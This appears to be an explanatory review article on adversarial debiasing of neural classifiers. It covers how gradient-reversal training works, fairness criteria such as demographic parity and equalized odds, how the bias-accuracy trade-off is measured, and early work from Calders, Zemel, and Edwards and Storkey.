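# The bias-accuracy trade-off in adversarial debiasing of neural classifiers and the evidence for it

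## How adversarial debiasing works and what the trade-off claim says

Adversarial debiasing is a method for training a neural network whose decisions should not depend on a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, race or age. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the first network's internal values. The first network is trained to do its own task well while making the adversary's predictions worse. The technique comes from domain adaptation, which aims to make a classifier work on data unlike its training data, such as real photographs after training on synthetic images. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied it to fairness by having the adversary predict gender or race instead of the domain the data came from.

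Later studies have often found that accuracy falls as the attribute becomes harder to recover. Researchers call this a trade-off between bias and accuracy, or between fairness and accuracy, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A neural classifier's encoder turns an input $X$ (such as a census record, a tweet or an X-ray) into a vector of numbers, the representation $Z$. A prediction layer then turns $Z$ into $\hat{Y}$, the network's estimate of the true label $Y$. The sensitive attribute is $A$, and we assume that $A$ and $Y$ are each 0 or 1.

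Deleting $A$ from the inputs does not keep it from influencing $\hat{Y}$ when other inputs carry the same information. Fairness researchers often use the Adult dataset, which consists of US census records, to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. It has a column for sex and a column called "relationship", whose values include "Wife" and "Husband". If the sex column is deleted, the relationship column still reveals the sex of every husband and wife in the data. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call such inputs "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

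*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) illustrates the effect with a small artificial example. The attribute $r$ is a coin flip, 0 or 1. A hidden quantity $v$ follows a normal distribution centred on $r$, and $u$ and $w$ are two noisy measurements of $v$. The label is 1 whenever $w$ is positive, and the classifier receives $r$ and $u$. Ordinary logistic regression learned roughly $\sigma(0.7u + 0.7r)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Without $r$, the model would still use $u$, which is higher on average in the group with $r = 1$. Training with an adversary changed the model to $\sigma(0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6)$. This model subtracts the difference between the groups' averages from $u$, and the result, $u - r$, is independent of $r$. The model needed $r$ as an input to make this correction, so deleting the attribute would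 have prevented it.

### The objective and one training step

Most later work uses the objective that Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wrote down for domains. In the notation of fairness it reads

$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_a) = \sum_i L_y^i(\theta_f, \theta_y) \; - \; \lambda \sum_i L_a^i(\theta_f, \theta_a)$$

Here $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_a$ are the weights of the encoder, the prediction layer and the adversary. The task loss $L_y$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and the adversary's loss $L_a$ is defined the same way for the attribute. Training adjusts the encoder and prediction weights to make $E$ small, and the adversary's weights to make $E$ large. Because $L_a$ has a minus sign in $E$, making $E$ large means making the adversary predict the attribute as well as it can. The adversary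 weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. At $\lambda = 0$ the encoder trains as if the adversary were not there.

One training step, with learning rate $\mu$, goes like this:

1. In the forward pass, the encoder turns a batch of examples into representations. From these the prediction layer computes a probability for the label and the adversary computes a probability for the attribute. Comparison with the known $Y$ and $A$ gives the two losses.
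2. The adversary's weights move so as to lower its own loss: $\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \mu \, \partial L_a / \partial \theta_a$.
3. The gradient of the adversary's loss travels back towards the encoder through a gradient reversal layer. This layer has no weights to learn. It leaves the numbers unchanged in the forward pass, and in the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$.
4. The encoder adds the reversed gradient to the one from the task and moves accordingly: $\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu \left( \partial L_y / \partial \theta_f - \lambda \, \partial L_a / \partial \theta_f \right)$. The prediction layer follows the task gradient alone.

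The reversal is easiest to see with the simplest adversary, the logistic one that *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) attaches to a single hidden layer. Suppose the adversary has weight vector $q$ and assigns a probability of 0.9 to $A = 1$ for a person who does have $A = 1$. The gradient of its loss with respect to the representation is $(0.9 - 1)\,q = -0.1q$. Ordinary training would therefore move the representation along $q$ and make the attribute even easier to predict. Flipping the sign moves the representation against $q$, which lowers the probability the adversary assigns to $A = 1$.

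The same arithmetic makes the method delicate. When the adversary is right and nearly certain (a probability of 0.999, say), it produces almost no gradient, so the encoder learns almost nothing from it. An adversary that has not yet learned much produces larger gradients, but they don't give the encoder useful guidance. Edwards and Storkey describe this problem. By default, they updated the adversary on one batch and the rest of the model on the next, instead of updating everything in one backward pass. They also tried freezing the adversary while its accuracy exceeded a threshold such as 90%, and freezing the encoder while the adversary's accuracy was under about 60%, which sometimes improved results.

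Adversarial debiasing has two degenerate solutions. A representation that is the same for everybody defeats any adversary, as Edwards and Storkey point out, but is useless for the task. Only the task loss discourages this solution, so a large enough $\lambda$ can push training towards it. The second solution becomes possible if the adversary's own layers are also trained towards wrong answers. The network could then keep a representation full of information about the attribute and flip the adversary's answer just before the output. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (2018) describes this as a way to "throw the game". The adversary must therefore train towards the right answer, and its gradient should change sign only where it enters the shared encoder.

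Gradient reversal is still used in much the same form. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and repeats training with adversary weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 to trace how performance changes with fairness.

### The projection update

Subtracting the adversary's gradient does not guarantee that a step makes the attribute harder to predict. If the task gradient points strongly the same way as the adversary's, the sum can still help the adversary. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the update. Writing $W$ for the classifier's weights, $L_P$ for its task loss, $L_A$ for the adversary's loss and $\alpha$ for the adversary weight, they move $W$ against

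$$\nabla_W L_P \; - \; \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P \; - \; \alpha \nabla_W L_A$$

The middle term is the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, and the formula takes it out.

Consider a network with two weights, a task gradient of (3, 4), an adversary gradient of (1, 0) and $\alpha = 1$. Plain subtraction gives (2, 4). Training steps the opposite way, so the first weight goes down, which also lowers the adversary's loss. The projection update gives (3, 4) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 4). Now the first weight goes up and the adversary's loss rises. The task loss still falls, because the change in the second weight lowers it by more than the change in the first raises it. If the task gradient were instead (3, 0.1), almost parallel to the adversary's, the update would be (−1, 0.1), and a small training step with it would raise the task loss. The projection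 ensures that a small step never helps the adversary, but it doesn't ensure that the step lowers the task loss.

(The formula also removes a component of the task gradient that happens to hurt the adversary, since it takes out everything along that line. The last term then has to do all the pushing.)

### Adversaries on the representation and on the output

In the method of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary receives only the classifier's output and, for some criteria, the true label. In the methods of Edwards and Storkey and of Ganin and Lempitsky, it receives the representation. *FairITR* (2026), a method for assigning treatments to individuals, also attaches its adversary to a hidden layer rather than the output.

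A representation-level adversary imposes a stronger condition than an output-level one. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) treats a classifier as a chain from input to representation to prediction, and processing along such a chain can't add information about the group. If $Z$ contains no information about $A$, then neither does any prediction computed from $Z$. The converse is false, because a representation might store gender in a coordinate to which the prediction layer gives zero weight. An output-level adversary couldn't predict gender from the output, but anyone who later trained a new classifier on $Z$ could still use it.

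Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) consider that second user in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, where a data owner sells representations to firms whose intentions the owner doesn't know. They score an adversary by adding its accuracy on the two groups and subtracting 1, so that guessing scores 0. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier built on $Z$ accepts group 0 more often than group 1. An adversary could guess group 0 whenever the classifier accepts and group 1 whenever it rejects, and its score would equal the difference in acceptance rates. The best possible adversary scores at least as high. So if the best adversary scores 0.05, no classifier built on $Z$ can have a gap in acceptance rates of more than five percentage points.

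The argument is more modest for an output-level adversary. Madras and colleagues observe that using an optimal adversary of this kind amounts to adding the fairness gap to the loss as a penalty, which other methods do without a second network.

All of this assumes the best possible adversary, which training may not find. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, therefore train a new classifier, the attacker, on the finished representations. If the attacker predicts the attribute better than chance, the attribute has leaked. In their experiments, it leaked even when the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance.

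Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) suspect in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* that requiring the representation to be independent of $A$, if enforced exactly, may reduce accuracy more than requiring this only of the output. In principle it need not, at least for a single task. An encoder could pass on only the output of the most accurate classifier whose output is independent of $A$. The representation would then be as independent of $A$ as that output, with the same accuracy. Any extra loss of accuracy from a representation-level adversary must therefore come from the limits of the networks, from the training, or from a wish to reuse the representation for other tasks.

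### Three fairness criteria and what the adversary receives

So far, "fair" has meant that the output is independent of the attribute. This is one of three common criteria, and the adversary's inputs determine which one the training enforces.

| Criterion | Condition | What an output-level adversary receives |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$ | The output, for all examples |
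| Equalized odds | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)$ for $y=0$ and $y=1$ | The output and the true label, for all examples |
| Equal opportunity | The same condition, for $y=1$ only | The output, only for examples with $Y=1$ |

In lending, with $Y = 1$ for people who repay, demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires approval rates to be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among those who would not. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among people who would repay.

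Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity because they saw faults in demographic parity. A bank can satisfy parity by approving good borrowers in one group and random applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect classifier violates parity, because approving exactly the people who will repay means approving different shares of each group. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds.

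The true label is itself informative about the attribute when base rates differ (the base rate is the share of a group with $Y = 1$). An adversary that is given the label therefore gains from the classifier's output only if the output reveals more about the attribute than the label does, and the classifier is penalized only for that extra information. Equal opportunity needs no extra input, only a different choice of training examples for the adversary. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with a filter for dangerous content that should not be biased by topic. When the adversary trains only on harmless posts, the representation can still encode topic-specific signs of danger, such as particular slurs, because nothing penalizes topic information in dangerous posts.

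Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that on balanced data, with equal numbers in every combination of label and attribute, a representation without leakage satisfies all three criteria. This is right for demographic parity but doesn't follow for equalized odds. On balanced data, a classifier that is always right for one group and always wrong for the other gives positive answers to half of each group. Its output is therefore independent of group membership, and an adversary without the label could not detect that the true positive rates are 100% for one group and 0% for the other.

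### Why the two losses conflict

An encoder can drop information that predicts only the attribute without hurting task accuracy, and it can keep information that predicts only the label. The difficulty is with information that predicts both, because removing it to hide the attribute can also lower task accuracy.

Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a classifier that sorts CVs into managerial and non-managerial. If few of the managers in the training data are women, any sign that a CV there belongs to a man is also evidence that it belongs to a manager. The task loss rewards the encoder for keeping such signs, and the adversary's loss rewards it for removing them. Some of these signs may also be real qualifications. Years of unbroken employment, for instance, could be relevant to managerial experience and also differ between men and women. The adversary's gradient contains no information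 about which part of such a feature is legitimate, so it pushes the encoder to remove all of it.

In the coin-flip example, 50% of the group with $r = 0$ have a positive label, compared with about 76% of the group with $r = 1$. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity must give both groups the same share of positive answers, so it would get some people wrong even if it could observe $w$ directly. Zhao and Gordon turn this observation into a lower bound on error. Under equalized odds, different base rates don't by themselves reduce accuracy. The conflict comes only from information about $r$ that the output contains beyond what the label provides, though there can still be a lot of it when the inputs are imperfect.

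### Three meanings of "trade-off"

When a study trains the same network with and without an adversary and finds accuracy two points lower with the adversary, that difference is a combined effect. At least three factors can contribute to it, and each corresponds to a different claim.

One claim is that any method of enforcing fairness must lose accuracy. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) defines this unavoidable loss as the difference in error between the best classifier whose fairness gap is at most some tolerance $\delta$ and the best unrestricted classifier. The loss therefore depends on the data, the fairness criterion and $\delta$. Papers often omit these conditions. For example, *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) introduces adversarial debiasing by calling the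 trade-off "inherent" and cites Zhao and Gordon, whose bound concerns demographic parity and is nontrivial only when base rates differ between groups.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) says more carefully that criteria demanding independence from the attribute tend to reduce accuracy, while criteria that match error rates often reduce it little or not at all. Matching error rates can still reduce accuracy, however. As *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) points out, if the most accurate model makes more errors on one group and nobody can improve it for that group, the only way to equalize errors is to do worse on the other. The same paper, on property tax assessment, notes that other researchers have improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data. This is consistent with the theory, which takes the available inputs as given, because better inputs change the limit.

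A second claim is that adversarial debiasing in particular loses accuracy, whether or not other methods do. Any loss beyond the unavoidable amount is excess loss, and unstable training is an obvious possible cause. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares methods on the Adult data with gender as the attribute. Adversarial debiasing reached 81.6% accuracy with a parity gap of 16.3 points, while a method that adds the parity gap to the loss as a penalty reached 82.4% with a gap of 1.3 points. The adversarial model was much less fair by that measure, so greater fairness cannot explain its lower accuracy. Its results also varied more from run to run, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of optimizing adversarial objectives. The comparison covers only one dataset, and the paper proposes a rival method, so its researchers had less reason to tune the adversary well. Still, the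 comparison shows that a drop in accuracy under adversarial training is not by itself evidence for the first claim.

The third claim is that accuracy is measured against test labels that may carry the bias the method is meant to remove. Suppose past managers turned down qualified women, and the dataset records these women as unsuitable. A classifier that repeats the managers' decisions is then counted as correct, and accepting the women is counted as an error. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) summarizes earlier work that simulated fair labels for the test set, scored classifiers against them, and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. Real datasets rarely include fair labels, so researchers have to simulate them by assuming how the recorded labels went wrong. How much of the measured accuracy loss disappears depends on that assumption.

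## How the loss of accuracy and the reduction in bias are measured

To measure the trade-off, researchers train one network without an adversary and others with one, then plot each network as a point, with accuracy on one axis and bias on the other. Accuracy and bias can each be measured in several ways, which often disagree. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 debiasing methods, including adversarial debiasing, in 938 combinations of method, task and model. The share of combinations with a significant loss of performance ranged from 42% to 66%, depending on which of 11 performance measures was used.

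### Measures of accuracy

Overall accuracy is the share of test examples whose recorded label the network predicts correctly. It means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a network that gives everyone the most common label. In the Adult data, 75.2% of people earn $50,000 or less, so predicting that for everyone gives 75.2% accuracy and a parity gap of zero. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, reports about 85.4% for a plain network. The plain network therefore gains about ten points over that baseline, and a debiased network that is two points less accurate loses about a fifth of the gain.

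Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A network that gives everyone the same answer scores 50% on it, however common each label is. But balanced accuracy corrects only for unequal labels, not for unequal groups. Suppose debiasing has the following effect on a test set of 1,000 people:

| | Plain network | Debiased network |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 (900 people) | 90% correct (810) | 92% correct (828) |
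| Group 1 (100 people) | 90% correct (90) | 72% correct (72) |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Joint error | 20% | 36% |

Overall accuracy stays the same because 18 extra correct answers in the large group offset 18 extra errors in the small one. If both labels are equally common in each group and the errors are split equally between them, balanced accuracy also stays at 90%. Joint error rises by 16 points because it adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by size. Zhao and Gordon state their lower bound in terms of joint error, so it does not translate directly into lost accuracy. In this test set, a joint error of 20% could mean an overall error of 2% if all the errors were in the small group, or 18% if they were all in the large one.

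AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. If training only shifts all the scores down, accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 may fall while AUC stays the same, and a new threshold would restore the accuracy. AUC is also more informative when one label is rare. In one census dataset in *FFB*, about 94% of people have the same label. The plain network's accuracy of 94.9% was barely better than that of always predicting the common label, but its AUC was 94.0%, against 50% for a random ranking.

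An average AUC can still hide a larger loss for one group. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues on photographs of skin lesions, with age as the sensitive attribute. The score for equalized odds improved from 86.8 to 93.3 out of 100. AUC fell by 1.6 points overall, but by 3.0 points for whichever age group had the lower AUC.

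A network is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out to be positive. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, so a network can lose calibration without losing accuracy. When base rates differ, scores that are independent of the group can't be calibrated within both groups, because they have the same average in both, and calibrated scores must average to each group's base rate. In the coin-flip example above, the base rates are 50% and about 76%. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would misprice some loans if its scores lost calibration, even if its approvals stayed the same.

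### Measures of bias

The parity gap is the difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions. The equalized-odds gap combines two differences, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. Chen and colleagues average them, while other researchers take the larger one or the sum. If the differences are 2 and 10 points, these methods give gaps of 6, 10 and 12 points, respectively.

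Whether a classifier appears biased can depend on whether the parity gap or the equalized-odds gap is used. In *FFB*, a plain network that predicted employment from US census data had a parity gap between men and women of 0.6 points and an equalized-odds gap of 10.8. An adversary that enforces demographic parity would have almost no parity gap to reduce on this task.

Tasks with many classes also require choosing how to combine the gaps across classes. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) sort biographies into 28 professions. For each profession, they add up how far each group's true positive rate lies from the overall rate. They then take the root mean square over professions, which gives large gaps extra weight. For two professions, gaps of 10 points each give a root mean square of 10, while gaps of 0 and 20 points give about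 14, though the average gap is 10 in both cases.

Leakage can be high even when all these gaps are zero, because the gaps describe the network's decisions and leakage describes its representation. Leakage is the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds chance, and chance is often higher than 50%. About 68% of the people in the Adult data are men, so an attacker that always guesses "man" is right 68% of the time without using the representation.

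### Why a fresh attacker is needed

In the attacker test, a researcher freezes the finished encoder, trains the attacker on its representations and scores the attacker on people outside its training data. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) used a similar test in *Learning Fair Representations*, before adversarial debiasing existed. They compared their predictor with one trained on the raw inputs, excluding the attribute, which indicated how much information there was to remove.

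The adversary's accuracy during training can understate how much information about the protected attribute remains in $Z$. Each update changes the encoder to defeat one adversary with its current weights, and the encoder can do this by putting the information into a form that this adversary has not yet learned to use. Only an optimal adversary's score limits the parity gap of later classifiers, and Edwards and Storkey call it unrealistic to expect to train the adversary to its optimum at every step. If the training adversary scores 0.02 but the best one would score 0.30, a classifier built on $Z$ could still have a gap of 30 points. The leaks that Elazar and Goldberg found show that this problem occurs in practice.

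An attacker that predicts the attribute proves that it has leaked, but when one attacker fails, another may still succeed. Zemel and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies only to the linear predictor they used. They represent each person by the probabilities of belonging to several prototypes, and their training pushes the two groups' average probabilities together. Suppose there are two prototypes and two groups of equal size. Everyone in group 0 has a probability of 0.5 for the first prototype, while in group 1 half the people have a probability of 0 and half have 1. The averages are equal, and a linear predictor scored by their method would do no better than guessing. However, a nonlinear attacker that checks whether the probability is 0.5 would identify everybody's group. It therefore makes sense to try several attackers, including some more powerful than the adversary.

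### From single networks to a Pareto front

To obtain a curve instead of a point, researchers repeat the training with different values of $\lambda$. Han and colleagues used values from 0.001 to 1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and averaged five runs with different random seeds at each setting. Suppose a smaller experiment of this kind gives these results, on data where 75% of the labels are negative:

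| Network | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ($\lambda = 0$) | 85% | 17 points |
| Mild ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 84% | 12 points |
| Medium ($\lambda = 1$) | 80% | 13 points |
| Strong ($\lambda = 10$) | 78% | 3 points |

The medium network is worse than the mild one on both counts, so nobody would have a reason to choose it. The other three form the Pareto front. Read from the front, a gap under 15 points costs one point of accuracy and a gap under 5 points costs seven. (Results out of order, like the medium network's, are no oddity of the example. In *FFB*, raising the control parameter reduced bias fairly reliably for most methods, but not for adversarial debiasing.)

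A Pareto front drawn from trained networks shows only the best of the networks that were trained. Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor define the true front in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) as the best performance that any representation and any classifier could reach at each level of fairness. They note that training can get stuck in poor solutions and is sensitive to its settings, so it is hard to tell how close a method's curve comes to the true front. If the plain network is near the optimum, the drop from it to the true front is the unavoidable loss, and the further drop to the method's curve is excess loss. A plot of the method's curve alone shows only the sum of the two.

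### Single-number summaries

When two methods' curves cross, neither is better everywhere, so researchers often use a summary score. One of the oldest is accuracy minus $t$ times the parity gap. Zemel and colleagues set $t = 1$, which weights accuracy and the gap equally. Edwards and Storkey varied $t$ from 0 to 3. They tried 100 random settings of their method on each of five data splits, chose the best setting for each $t$ on validation data, and reported its score on test data.

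In the example, the plain network has the best score for $t$ below 0.2, the mild network for $t$ between 0.2 and about 0.67, and the strong network for higher values. Edwards and Storkey's plots contain similar jumps, where a small change in $t$ led to a different kind of model.

Han and colleagues use the distance to the optimum (DTO), the straight-line distance between a network's point and the point of perfect accuracy and perfect fairness. They measure fairness by true positive rates, but the calculation works the same way for the parity gap. The mild network falls short of the ideal by 16 points of accuracy and 12 points of fairness, so its distance is $\sqrt{16^2 + 12^2} = 20$. The strong network's distance is $\sqrt{22^2 + 3^2} \approx 22.2$. The mild network is therefore better by DTO, although the strong network is better by accuracy minus the gap with $t = 1$, scoring 75 against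 72.

The two summaries disagree because squaring gives more weight to the larger shortfall, which here is in accuracy. Much of that shortfall does not come from debiasing, since even the plain network is wrong 15% of the time. If the ideal point were at 85% accuracy, the highest that any of these networks reached, the distances would be about 12.0 for the mild network and 7.6 for the strong one, and the ranking would reverse. A DTO score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the ideal point.

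*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead tests whether a method is more accurate than a crude alternative with the same gap. The alternative requires no training and replaces a random selection of the plain network's predictions with the most common label. In the example, replacing a share $p$ of the predictions reduces the expected gap to $17(1-p)$ points and the expected accuracy to $85 - 10p$ percent. Matching the mild network's gap of 12 points means replacing about 29% of the predictions, which leaves 82.1% accuracy. The mild network passes because its accuracy is 84%. The strong network passes narrowly, with 78% against 76.8%. The medium network fails because its accuracy is only 80%, and random replacement would reach the same gap with 82.6%.

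Hort and colleagues tested 12 debiasing methods this way. In 15% of cases the trade-off was worse than the crude baseline, and in another 34% accuracy fell and bias rose. The test is a minimal standard, and its strictness depends on the data. If the labels were equally common, replacing every prediction would reduce accuracy to 50%. The baseline accuracy at a gap of 13 points would then be about 76.8%, and the medium network would pass. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) still uses the baseline, together with significance tests and a measure of effect size.

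Comparing methods by the scores of single networks also requires a rule for choosing which network represents each method. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, compared three adversarial methods and one that repeatedly removes directions in the representation that predict the attribute. They chose a network for each method by seven rules, such as highest accuracy or best fairness within ten points of the plain network's accuracy, and compared the chosen networks by DTO. Each of the four methods came first under at least one rule.

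*Fair Enough* proposes scoring the area under the whole trade-off curve, which avoids having to choose a single network. Newer papers use similar measures. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) finds the Pareto front on validation data, computes the area on test data and averages over seeds. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compares methods by hypervolume, the area that a set of models covers relative to a fixed reference point, and also examines the variation across seeds. The area under the whole curve includes levels of fairness that a particular user may not care about, so *Fair Enough* also proposes computing it over only an acceptable part of the curve.

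### What can create or hide a trade-off

The apparent loss of accuracy depends heavily on how well each network is tuned. Debiasing appears to cause no loss when the plain network is badly tuned, because that network's accuracy is already low, and appears to cause a large loss when the adversary is badly tuned. Tan and colleagues used over 10,000 GPU hours to tune every method separately on each dataset, and found that many debiasing methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned plain network. The choice of optimizer mattered a good deal, and the best one differed between datasets, so using the same optimizer throughout can accidentally favour one method.

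Han and colleagues chose the general training settings that maximized the plain network's accuracy, then reused them for the debiased networks and varied only the debiasing parameters. This saves a lot of computation, but it favours the plain network and may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Comparing accuracies across papers is even less reliable. *FFB* lists the accuracies that five papers report on the Adult data, and they differ by as much as 17 points, far more than most estimates of the loss from debiasing.

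Choosing $\lambda$ on the test data biases the result the other way. If twenty networks are equally good and their measured results differ only by luck, a researcher who picks the best on the test set will report that luck as an improvement. Choosing on validation data avoids this, and the test results then often show how fragile the choice was. Tan and colleagues sorted the networks they chose into categories, according to whether each group did better or worse than with the plain network. With the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, the chosen network fell into the same category on validation and test data for only three of seven datasets.

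Results vary more with the random seed in adversarial training than in ordinary training. For tweet sentiment classification, Han and colleagues report a mean accuracy over five runs of 72.3% for the plain network, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For standard adversarial training, the mean was 68.1% and the standard deviation 10.1 points. Four runs at about 72.6% and one at 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing when two labels are equally common, would produce almost exactly these figures. The mean and spread of the fairness score fit the same pattern, since a network that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups. If that is what happened, the typical debiased network lost no accuracy, and the apparent four-point drop in accuracy came from a single failed run.

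Bias measurements are often noisier than accuracy measurements. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses six runs to estimate how many seeds researchers would need to compare speech-recognition models. One seed was enough to detect a moderate difference in one comparison of ethnic groups, but one comparison of accents required 94, which the paper calls "more than anyone will train". These estimates are rough because they are based on only six runs. The test set adds uncertainty that more seeds won't remove. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) trains with five seeds and also resamples its 1,000 test documents to obtain intervals for the parity gap. Under one definition, its protected group contains only 59 documents. In a group that small, a positive rate near 50% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so researchers could not be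 sure that a debiasing method had halved a ten-point gap.

Finally, a smaller loss of accuracy may mean only that a method did less debiasing. In the tweet experiment, FairBatch had the best DTO. It uses no adversary and instead adjusts how often training uses examples from each group. Its fairness score was 90.5 out of 100, and Han and colleagues note that it could not go much higher. Their best adversarial variant had a slightly worse DTO (27.9 against 27.5) but reached a fairness score of 95.9, so only the adversarial variant would suit a user who needs at least 95. Comparing accuracy at the same level of fairness avoids this problem, provided that fairness is measured by the criterion the adversary enforces. A standard adversary pushes the network towards demographic parity, while the fairness score in this experiment depends on true positive rates. When base rates differ, the network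 may lose accuracy by moving towards demographic parity, which the score does not measure.

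## The first reports, from 2009 to 2018

The idea that fairness reduces accuracy is older than adversarial debiasing. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints*, looked for accurate classifiers whose predictions are independent of a binary attribute. They concluded that lowering the dependency requires giving up some accuracy. If the training labels depend on the attribute, the predictions of a classifier that reproduces them do too.

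A method that Kamiran and Calders published in the same year shows the trade-off in its simplest form. Zemel and colleagues describe it as "massaging" the data. It uses naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, to rank people by their probability of a positive label. It then changes the labels of the highest-ranked negative cases in the protected group until both groups have the same share of positives, and a second classifier trains on the new labels. If 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have a positive label, the method relabels 20 women. A classifier that learned the new labels perfectly would have no parity gap, but it would make 20 errors against the original labels, for an accuracy of 90%. No classifier with equal positive rates for both groups could make fewer errors. These errors may not be a real loss, since Calders and colleagues were concerned with data whose dependence on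 the attribute is undesirable to begin with.

### Prototypes and the first transfer test

Zemel and colleagues moved the correction from the labels to the representation. Their encoder describes each person by $K$ probabilities, one for each of $K$ prototypes, which are points in the same space as the inputs. The closer person $x_n$ is to prototype $v_k$, the higher the probability:

$$M_{n,k} = \frac{\exp(-d(x_n, v_k))}{\sum_{j} \exp(-d(x_n, v_j))}$$

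The distance $d$ gives each input a learned weight, which can differ between the groups. The prediction is a weighted sum, $\hat{y}_n = \sum_k M_{n,k} w_k$, with every $w_k$ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes a loss with three terms:

$$L = c_z L_z + c_x L_x + c_y L_y$$

$L_z$ is the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype, summed over all prototypes. $L_x$ is the squared error when a decoder rebuilds the inputs from the prototypes, and $L_y$ is the ordinary task loss. $L_z$ serves the same purpose as the adversary in later methods, but it is a fixed formula instead of a trained network.

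Because the prediction is a weighted sum, equal average probabilities give the two groups equal average scores, but not necessarily equal acceptance rates. In the earlier example with two prototypes, everyone in group 0 has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while half of group 1 has 1 and 0 and the other half has 0 and 1. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.3, everyone in group 0 scores 0.6, while half of group 1 scores 0.9 and the other half scores 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of group 0 and only half of group 1.

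Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

- German Credit has 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit. The sensitive attribute was age.
- Adult, with 45,222 people in their version, had gender as the sensitive attribute.
- Heritage Health has 147,473 patients. The task was to predict whether a patient would spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the attribute was whether the patient was over 65.

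These datasets have had a long life: *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) still uses all three.

The prototype method was compared with plain logistic regression, the massaging method and a logistic regression with a fairness penalty. The results appear in bar charts without exact figures. On all three datasets, the prototype method had very small parity gaps and what the paper calls "fairly high accuracy". The massaging method did well on Adult but much worse on Health.

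The prototype method may have given up more accuracy than fairness required. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) compared the results of Zemel and colleagues with those of a method that "repairs" the input data before an ordinary classifier trains on it. On the German and Adult datasets, for any level of fairness, some combination of repaired data and classifier was more accurate than the competing methods. The comparison somewhat favours the repair method, because the researchers could choose from three classifiers and eleven strengths of repair.

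In the transfer test, Zemel and colleagues checked whether the representation would still be useful and fair for a task it had not been built for. They removed age from the Adult inputs and trained the prototypes as before, with income as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute. They then trained one linear predictor of age on the finished representation and another on the raw inputs. Using the representation instead of the raw inputs reduced accuracy by less than 7% and discrimination (the parity gap) by more than 97%.

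These figures are hard to interpret, although they suggest a very favorable trade-off. The 97% must be a relative reduction, since a 97-point gap between men and women in predicted age is hardly possible. The 7% could be relative or in percentage points. Zemel and colleagues also don't report the accuracy of giving everyone the more common age label. If that accuracy were only slightly lower, a predictor that had learned almost nothing about age could produce both numbers.

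### An autoencoder with no adversary

In November 2015 two groups published neural methods for removing a sensitive attribute from a representation. Edwards and Storkey used an adversary, but Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) did not use one in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*.

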